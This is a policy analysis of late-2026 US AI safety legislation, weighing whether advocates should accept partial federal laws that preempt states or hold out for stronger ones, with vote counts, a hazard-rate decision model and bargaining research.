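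The bill could also hurt smaller ones. The day before its release, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He had resisted regulation long before anyone proposed a ban, so the bill did not create his opposition. But it gives opponents an easy way to describe an audit law as the first step toward a general ban.

Radicals can also attack moderates directly. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. If voters believe that, they may see a moderate group as a friend of the industry instead of a reasonable critic. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, also saw a problem with the March data center bill, because its supporters wanted a moratorium for many reasons, including electricity prices and jobs, and catastrophic risk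 was a very minor one. He still thought AI populism might be the only way to get extinction risk onto the political agenda.

### Can the groups divide the work?

One response to the disagreement is to let each group do what it does best. Groups that want a pause can explain the danger and ask for everything they think is necessary, while moderate groups can negotiate over audits and incident reports. Neither has to persuade the other, and the movement keeps both ambitious and achievable proposals before Congress.

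Having some groups demand a pause while others seek smaller bills works well while no vote is near. PauseAI loses nothing when Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a better audit clause, and a briefing about extinction may make a senator more willing to meet an audit expert. But the two kinds of group compete for some of the same donors and staff. Haines's study suggests this competition can favor moderates, since donations to the two most radical civil rights groups fell after 1965.

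When a partial law reaches the floor, a group that wants a pause can call the bill far too weak without asking senators to reject it, or it can ask them to vote no. Moderates can still make their deal if the group only criticizes the bill, but lobbying against it may take away votes the deal needs, particularly from progressive Democrats who have already endorsed a ban.

Moderate negotiators can tell a bill's sponsors that stronger terms would prevent opposition from groups that demand a ban or pause. That threat works only if those groups might oppose the bill. But if they will oppose every partial law, sponsors have no reason to make concessions to them. A group that wants to improve a partial law therefore has to be willing to accept some versions and reject others, and moderate groups have to make the same judgment.

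The terms of preemption also affect groups that would never help negotiate them. A campaign for a pause in California would face a new legal obstacle if Congress barred states from restricting AI development. Groups that demand a ban or pause therefore have a reason to join the debate over how a partial law would limit states, even if they consider its safety duties almost worthless.

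## What could the next Congress pass?

Advocates who turned down the 2026 bills now mostly hope for a stronger law from the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers and have already drafted bills that would leave stronger state laws in force. But they will not have enough Senate votes to end a filibuster alone, and President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

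### The new majorities

In the November 3 election, Democrats flipped seven Republican Senate seats, giving them at least 54. The Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

The result makes a new moratorium on state AI laws much less likely. Republicans will have at most 46 senators, so they would need at least 14 Democrats to end a filibuster, and Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. Waiting has largely worked for advocates whose main fear was that Congress would override state laws and offer nothing in return. The administration can still challenge state laws in court under the December 2025 executive order.

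Democrats will also gain powers that don't depend on the president's signature. They can investigate the administration and block its nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Committee chairs will have subpoena power (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). A chair could use it to demand an AI company's records of a dangerous incident, which no federal law yet requires the company to report.

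Democrats usually choose the most senior Democrat on a committee to chair it. Maria Cantwell would then chair Senate Commerce, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey would chair House Energy and Commerce. Both have sponsored federal privacy bills that would have overridden state laws, Pallone in 2022 and Cantwell in 2024. Advocates therefore can't assume that Democratic chairs will reject every bill that preempts state laws.

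A dispute over whether to create a separate Senate committee for AI adds some uncertainty. A new committee could give the subject more time and staff, but existing chairs would have to give up some of their authority. If senators spend the spring arguing over who handles AI bills, they will have less time to work on the bills themselves.

### Bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Two House plans from November would let states go further than the federal rules. One is Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which she co-wrote. The other is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

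The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees that would handle it.

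By December 4 they had a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revision and with the MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
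| **Sponsors** | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) |
| **Who evaluates models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| **Control over release** | The commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model | Developers need approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model |
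| **Stronger state laws** | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in several ways. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what Greg Casar wants from his "skinny bill".

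A letter to Senate leaders on September 16 gives a useful yardstick for these bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed it with the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, along with allies such as Common Sense Media. They listed three minimum terms:

- binding safety standards that the government sets
- mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models
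- a federal floor that states can exceed

The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three. The revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the July version, meets the third, but it still has no binding federal safety standards. The signers would therefore have to decide whether to accept less than their stated minimum, even though the bill no longer includes preemption.

Trahan seems to have lost her Republican support because she removed preemption. The July bill had three sponsors from each party, but by early December only one of the new bills, the SAFE AI Act, had a Republican sponsor. Trahan said she was still talking to Jay Obernolte, her original partner. If he returns only in exchange for some limits on the states, advocates will face much the same choice as in July.

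The SAFE AI Act would also take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in June 2027, most of the duties on companies would begin in December 2028, after the next presidential election. An advocate who expects catastrophically dangerous models within two years would get little from the act except the emergency power.

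### Counting the votes

The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted. It uses 54 Democratic senators and the estimate of 255 House Democrats.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass the House** | 218 | None |
| **End a Senate filibuster** | 60 | 6 |
| **Override a veto in the House** | 290 | 35 |
| **Override a veto in the Senate** | 67 | 13 |

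In the next Senate, a bill backed by every Democrat would need six Republicans to end a filibuster, down from 13 in the outgoing Senate, which had 47 Democrats. That is a big improvement, but it is not clear who the six would be. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed narrower AI safety bills, but neither has said he would vote for anything as broad as the SAFE AI Act. The Republicans who negotiated with Amy Klobuchar in 2026 were discussing a bill that would override state laws.

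Maloy gives a reason why other Republicans might support a bill without preemption. A conservative who wants Utah to write its own laws can back federal safety rules more comfortably if Utah keeps that power. Several Republican senators and governors made a similar argument against the 2025 moratorium. But objecting when Congress takes power from the states is easier than voting for new federal regulation. One House sponsor is also weak evidence of how six senators would vote.

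The count also assumes that Democrats stay united. Mesa notes that in 2021 Democrats held the White House and both chambers, but President Biden's main domestic spending plan still collapsed because they fought over it. The incoming members include moderates such as Roy Cooper of North Carolina and at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America. If four progressive senators rejected an audit bill as too weak, its sponsors would need 10 Republicans instead of six.

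Democrats could change the Senate's rules to pass a bill with a simple majority, but they would gain little while Trump could veto the result.

### Would Trump veto a safety bill?

*How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that Trump keeps his veto for the whole of the next Congress. He seems likely to veto a bill that Democrats pass mostly on their own, because he has dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity and his administration has generally argued for light regulation.

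The administration's actions have been less consistent. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Trump would therefore have trouble arguing that audits or government control over releases are unacceptable in principle.

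State law may be the harder issue. Trump has asked for "only One Rulebook" since 2025, and the new bills would let states add to the federal rules. Democrats might have to offer some preemption to get his signature. They would have more leverage than in 2026, because they could refuse to hold a vote on a preemption bill. But advocates who had waited for a law without preemption might still be asked to accept some.

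Trump could also say that Congress doesn't need to act because his administration is already handling the problem. That would be a weak reason not to pass a law, since a president can drop an informal requirement at any time and a company has few protections against an unfair one. Still, it might be enough for a Republican senator who doesn't want to vote against either safety or Trump.

Overriding a veto would take at least 13 Republican votes in the Senate, more than a quarter of the party's members there. Large majorities in both parties overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits. A modest AI measure in the 2027 defense bill might survive a veto the same way, if negotiators agreed to include it.

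Spending bills offer a smaller opportunity. Democrats could use them to give CAISI more money and staff, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the increase. A larger budget would make a later law work better, though it would not let CAISI block a model.

### Other demands on Congress

AI bills will also have to compete with other priorities for Congress's time. The day after the election, Democrats were discussing how to lower prices, make health care easier to get and end a conflict in the Middle East, according to News From The States' *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises* (2026).

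Other AI issues could take up much of the attention that remains. Members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in early December over chips that may have reached China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take over. Hearings are easier to hold than bills are to pass, because a chair can hold them without the other party's support. Investigations could keep AI in the news all year without bringing a frontier safety bill closer to passing.

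The 2028 presidential election gives Democrats mixed incentives. Passing a law would let them claim an achievement, but some might rather campaign against Trump's record than share credit with him. Trahan has argued that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards voters want. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican cosponsor of the House kill switch bill, wants his party to answer voters' concerns with safeguards that still let the industry move quickly.

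Voters seem to want some safeguards on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A 91% majority must include most Republicans, so a veto could embarrass Trump. But he could probably satisfy many of them by signing a modest bill.

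### Two forecasts for 2027

Published forecasts disagree about how much the election will change. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, argues that the new majorities could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but are unlikely to end the patchwork of state laws. It also reports that technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote and links the loss to the new Congress. Investors may have been reacting to possible limits on data centers as much as to safety rules, so the fall in prices is poor evidence that a frontier safety law is coming.

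Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute expects less. He agrees that members of the new Congress want what he calls heavy-handed regulation, but thinks the veto creates an opening for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Cato generally opposes regulation, so it would also prefer this outcome. His forecast depends on the administration continuing to favor light regulation, and the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors gives some reason to doubt that it will.

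The two forecasts could both be right. Congress could investigate AI companies aggressively, which doesn't require Trump's signature, and also pass a fairly modest federal standard that he would sign. States could keep their own laws, at least on subjects the federal standard did not cover. Advocates would then probably get more oversight than they got from the outgoing Congress, but much less than the SAFE AI Act would provide.

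Tougher oversight seems the most likely of the outcomes in the two forecasts, because Democrats can provide it alone. A law as strong as the SAFE AI Act seems unlikely before 2029 unless another alarming incident persuades Republicans or Trump to change position. The odds of a modest law are harder to judge. It would need votes from perhaps six Republican senators and the signature of a president who wants preemption, and each concession to them could lose Democratic votes.

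### Signs to watch for in early 2027

Advocates could learn a good deal from what happens in the six months after the new Congress takes office.

| Event | Waiting is paying off if | Waiting is failing if |
|---|---|---|
| **Bills return** | Sponsors reintroduce them by February with more Republicans | Only Democrats sign on, or the text gets weaker |
| **Senate support** | Several Republicans back a bill that keeps a federal floor | Republicans support only bills with broad preemption |
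| **Committee work** | Cantwell's or Pallone's committee schedules a markup by the summer | Committees hold hearings but schedule no votes |
| **White House position** | Officials negotiate over the text | Officials threaten a veto of any bill without preemption |
| **Money** | Spending bills give CAISI more staff | CAISI's budget stays flat |

A formal veto threat would be an especially clear signal. The White House often publishes a Statement of Administration Policy before a major vote, and it can use the statement to warn that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. If the White House objected only to a particular clause, sponsors would know what they had to trade away, but if it objected to all new duties for developers, they would have little to negotiate.

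More Republican sponsors would be better evidence than more ambitious bills that a stronger law can pass, because Democrats can easily write a stronger bill that has no chance of becoming law. The July FRONTIER Act is a fair baseline because it might have become law if advocates and Congress had accepted it in 2026. If no bill at least that strong has had a committee vote by the August 2027 recess, advocates who waited will have lost a year and will be close to another election season.

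## How can the choice be calculated?

Two advocates who agree about what the next Congress is likely to pass can still disagree about accepting a partial law if one expects catastrophic harm much sooner than the other. A small model of the choice shows which disagreements change the answer, but not who is right, because most of its inputs are guesses.

### The six numbers

The model compares holding out under present state law with accepting a partial federal law. In both cases, Congress may pass a strong law later, but serious harm may come first. The model assigns no value to protection that arrives after the harm. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

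| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | Yearly value of protection under present state law | 1 |
| **p** | Yearly value under the partial law, minus any state protection it removes | 2 |
| **S** | Yearly value under a strong law | 6 |
| **h0** | Yearly rate at which a strong law arrives if advocates hold out | 0.30 |
| **h1** | Yearly rate at which a strong law arrives after a partial one | 0.15 |
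| **r** | Yearly rate at which serious harm arrives | 0.5 or 0.2 |

The last three are hazard rates, meaning the chance that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on pausing AI development, gives the example of a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, which adds up to about 11% over a year. A yearly rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of harm within a year and an average wait of two years, while a rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance and an average wait of five years.

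A strong law already in force is worth S/r, its yearly value multiplied by the average number of years before harm arrives. If advocates hold out, they get s each year until either harm or a strong law arrives, which takes 1/(r + h0) years on average. The chance that the strong law comes first is h0/(r + h0), and if it does, they then get S/r. Adding the two parts gives the value of holding out, and the same steps give the value of accepting:

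- Holding out is worth (s + h0·S/r)/(r + h0).
- Accepting is worth (p + h1·S/r)/(r + h1).

### A worked example

In the example, the partial law doubles the protection that state law provides but halves the rate at which a strong law arrives. An advocate who expects harm fairly soon might set r at 0.5, which makes a strong law worth 12. Accepting is then worth (2 + 0.15 × 12)/0.65, or 5.85, which is slightly more than the value of holding out, (1 + 0.30 × 12)/0.80, or 5.75.

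An advocate who expects harm later might set r at 0.2, which makes a strong law worth 30. Holding out is then worth 20.0 and accepting is worth 18.6, so holding out is the better choice. The two advocates agree about the bill and about Congress, and differ only over how soon harm is likely.

Simplifying the comparison shows that accepting is better when (p − s)/(S − s) is greater than (h0 − h1)/(r + h0). The left side is the share of the gap between present law and a strong law that the partial law closes immediately, which is 20% in the example. The right side measures how much the partial law delays the strong one, relative to how quickly either harm or a strong law would otherwise arrive. It is about 19% when r is 0.5 and 30% when r is 0.2. The two options are equal when r is 0.45, which means an average wait of just over two years for the harm.

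The rule also gives a break-even value for h1, the lowest rate at which accepting is as good as holding out. It is 0.14 when r is 0.5 and 0.20 when r is 0.2. The table shows how the break-even value changes when one of the other numbers changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even h1 at r = 0.5 | Break-even h1 at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| **Partial law worth 3 instead of 2** | Accepting wins even at zero | 0.10 |
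| **Partial law worth 1.5** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **Strong law worth 11 instead of 6** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **h0 of 0.10 instead of 0.30** | Accepting wins even at zero | 0.04 |
| **Partial law worth 0.5** | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The choice depends heavily on h0, which is uncertain. If h0 is low, a strong law is unlikely to come soon anyway, so the partial law has little to delay. Leicht in effect claimed that h0 was low by warning in 2025 that later offers would be worse, while Hashim's hopes rested partly on public support that might keep it high. Trump's veto is a reason to expect a low h0 until 2029.

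Debating the exact value of a strong law (S) is less useful, because raising S from 6 to 7 moves the break-even h1 by less than 0.03 in either case.

### When preemption makes the partial law worse than state law

In the last row of the table, the partial law removes more state protection than it adds, so p is below s. Accepting it is then better only if it brings the strong law closer, making h1 higher than h0 by enough to make up for the protection lost in the meantime. If p and r are both 0.5, h1 would have to reach 0.38, compared with an h0 of 0.30.

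Expecting harm soon no longer always favors accepting the partial law. A higher r favors the law when p is above s, because it provides more protection right away, but counts against it when p is below s, because there is less time for a better law to follow. An advocate who argues that time is short still has to show that the bill protects people better than the state laws it replaces.

Both s and p should be averages over the years of waiting. Bullock's main objection to the June 2026 draft was in effect that s would rise. A bill could be better than today's state laws but worse than those the states would otherwise have had by 2029. Similarly, p could rise if officials had the power to tighten the federal rules.

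Advocates should accept the partial law if it is better than state law and doesn't delay a strong federal law, and refuse it if it is worse than state law and doesn't speed up a strong one. They need to calculate only when the partial law is better than state law but delays a strong one, or is worse but speeds one up. Older laws, such as those on cigarettes and car exhaust, give mixed evidence about whether h1 is usually above or below h0.

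### Who gains from a bad fallback

Political scientists and economists have studied the same kind of choice for decades. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes local votes on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters can only approve it or accept an amount fixed by law.

Suppose an official proposes a budget, and the decisive voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejecting the proposal leaves a fallback budget of $8 million, this voter will approve anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is $4 million, the official can get $16 million. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more the official can get. Voters can't hold out for their favorite budget because nobody else may propose one.

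Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, tested this with school budgets in Oregon. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected the budget often fell back to very low or zero spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's dollar spending. The change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval of large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

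For AI bills, the fallback is state law. Each new state frontier safety law raises s, so sponsors have to offer more to make a federal bill attractive. Federal lawsuits against state AI laws could lower s, and advocates might then accept a bill they would otherwise have refused. Advocates who want better terms from Congress therefore have a reason to defend state laws in court, even if they would prefer a national rule.

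Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote with no later rounds. In the small model, this means setting h0 and h1 to zero, which reduces the rule to accepting if p is above s. Advocates who hold out are betting on another round.

More rounds of bargaining don't necessarily help people who can only accept or reject an offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that a proposer who can keep making new proposals, each adapted to the current fallback, can gain almost complete control of the outcome under fairly common conditions. Linking unrelated issues, much as supporters of preemption tried to do with child safety in June 2026, makes this easier. But no one in Congress has that much control over proposals, because committee chairs, party leaders and the other chamber can all block or rewrite a bill.

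### When today's law becomes the next fallback

A law normally stays in force until Congress replaces it, so each agreement sets the fallback for the next negotiation. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that this makes people disagree more often than their preferences alone would. In their example, both parties might want a temporary increase in spending during a recession, but fiscal conservatives may still vote no because they expect the other party to block cuts when the economy recovers.

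In a 2011 version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper calculated the size of the effect for two players whose preferences shift over time and who must both agree to any change. In one case, the players wanted different policies 34% of the time but voted for different policies 77% of the time. Each expected the other to defend the current law, which gave both more reason to defend it. Dziuda and Loeper also show that even players with very similar preferences can end up in complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

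Requiring more people to agree makes this worse, because more people can block a change and those who can block it become more protective of the fallback they prefer. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto both have this effect. A senator who would accept limits on state AI laws for three years might well refuse them with no end date, and a senator who dislikes regulation might treat emergency orders the same way.

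Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is an automatic sunset, which returns the law to a fixed fallback so that nobody has to fear being stuck with today's deal. They note that the players benefit as a group, but an individual player may still prefer a permanent law. By their reasoning, adding a sunset to the FRONTIER Act could make a deal easier to reach, although developers who want permanent national rules would object.

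### When reformers should wait for an election

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) adds an election between two rounds of bargaining. Reformers who expect both the next proposer and the next person with a veto to favor reform may do better by holding back now. A small reform makes the law more tolerable to a moderate ally, who will accept less change later.

In the worked example, suppose the decisive senator in a friendlier Congress ideally wants protection worth 3.5. If the current law provides 1, the senator will accept anything up to 6, because 1 and 6 are equally far from 3.5. If a partial law has already raised protection to 2, the senator will accept no more than 5. The partial law then weakens the later law as well as delaying it. With r at 0.5, the value of accepting falls from 5.85 to 5.38, which makes holding out the better choice.

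The advice reverses when reformers expect gridlock. If the next proposer and the next veto holder are unlikely to agree on anything, a partial law now won't prevent a better one later, so reformers should accept what they can get. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 while Trump keeps his veto, which looks more like gridlock than a friendly majority. Reformers who expect both the president and Congress to favor strong AI rules in 2029 have a better reason to wait, if they think harm is unlikely before then.

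Opponents of reform can make the same calculation. When they expect reformers to take power soon, they may offer a small reform to prevent a larger one. If the conditions are strong enough, they will offer even more than the reformers would propose. A surprisingly generous offer just before an election can therefore be a sign that opponents expect to lose.

Buisseret and Bernhardt illustrate this with the British House of Lords. In 1958 a Conservative government modernized the chamber by adding members who had not inherited their seats, over bitter opposition from the Labour Party. Forty years later a Conservative member of Parliament argued that such reforms had protected the chamber from abolition. In 1969 left-wing Labour members who favored abolition helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken the Lords because they feared a reformed chamber would last longer.

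TheClean.org, a coalition that opposed a 2009 US climate bill, worried that the public would see a signing ceremony and conclude that "the problem is solved". That fear was reasonable, but the bill's failure did not lead to a stronger law. The bill passed the House but was never enacted, and Congress has not passed a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions since.

### When the danger is not constant

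r is fixed in the small model, but AI risk may rise sharply as the technology improves. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how fast capabilities advance. In one illustrative scenario, a rapid advance lasts 18 months, and three-quarters of the accumulated risk falls in the last three months.

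In a case like that, the most important factor is which law is in force when the danger peaks. Suppose harm could come only on one known date, with the other numbers in the worked example unchanged. Accepting the partial law is better if that date is less than about 18 months away, and holding out is better if it is later.

A good law should also reduce r, which the model keeps the same under every law. If a partial law reduced r, the case for accepting it would be stronger. If a strong law reduced r further, both options would be worth more, but the one that leads to a strong law sooner would usually gain more. The rates h0 and h1 also vary over time, since Congress passes bills in bursts around elections, crises and deadlines.

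### Worse laws, courts and allies

Congress could also make the law worse, as it nearly did with the moratorium in 2025. Suppose a permanent moratorium would leave no protection, and passing a partial law would rule one out. In the original example, holding out was clearly better when r was 0.2, but adding even a 0.04 yearly rate for the moratorium makes accepting the partial law slightly better. Buisseret and Bernhardt similarly find that a far-sighted veto holder may accept a change for the worse to prevent a more extreme one. This reason for accepting a deal has been weaker since the November election.

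Nobody will know exactly what p is until courts interpret the preemption clause. If a narrow reading would make the law worth 3, a broad one would make it worth zero, and both are equally likely, an advocate can use the average, 1.5, for p. In the example, that is low enough to make holding out the better choice at either value of r. A broad reading might also lower h1, because states could no longer test stronger rules for Congress to copy.

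The model also leaves out allies. Deserting them could lower h1 and hurt causes that the model doesn't count. When r is 0.5, accepting beats holding out by only 0.1, or about five weeks of protection under present state law, so even a small loss of trust would outweigh the gain.

### Bluffing

Advocates may also refuse a bill they would privately accept, in order to get a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies this tactic when a proposer can keep making offers but doesn't know how much change the other side wants. In some outcomes, the proposer gives way quickly and the side with the veto gets nearly the policy it wants.

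In other outcomes the bluff fails because the proposer begins with a modest change that only someone fairly content with present law would accept. Anyone who refuses reveals that they want a larger change, and the proposer can then insist on one close to its own ideal. Both outcomes can occur under the same conditions, depending on what each side expects of the other, so a safety group that refuses a bill can't be sure which to expect.

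### How much advocates can change the outcome

Advocates can only make one outcome somewhat more likely, but the model compares the two outcomes as if advocates could choose between them. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimated the effect of lobbying on 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying alone would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points.

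Lobbying can matter more in a close fight over a major bill. According to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), lobbying cut the 2009 climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Companies that expected to gain spent more, but those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively. If AI lobbying works the same way, safety groups may find it easier to help stop a bad bill than to help pass a good one.

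With r at 0.2, holding out beats accepting by about 1.4. A group that can change the partial law's chance of passing by one percentage point can change the expected outcome by only a hundredth of that, or 0.014. But if it deserts its allies to support the bill, it may lose their trust even if the bill fails. Small influence can still be worthwhile when the stakes are large. Kang estimated that energy companies earned average returns of more than 130% on their lobbying, because the typical policy was worth over $500 million to them.
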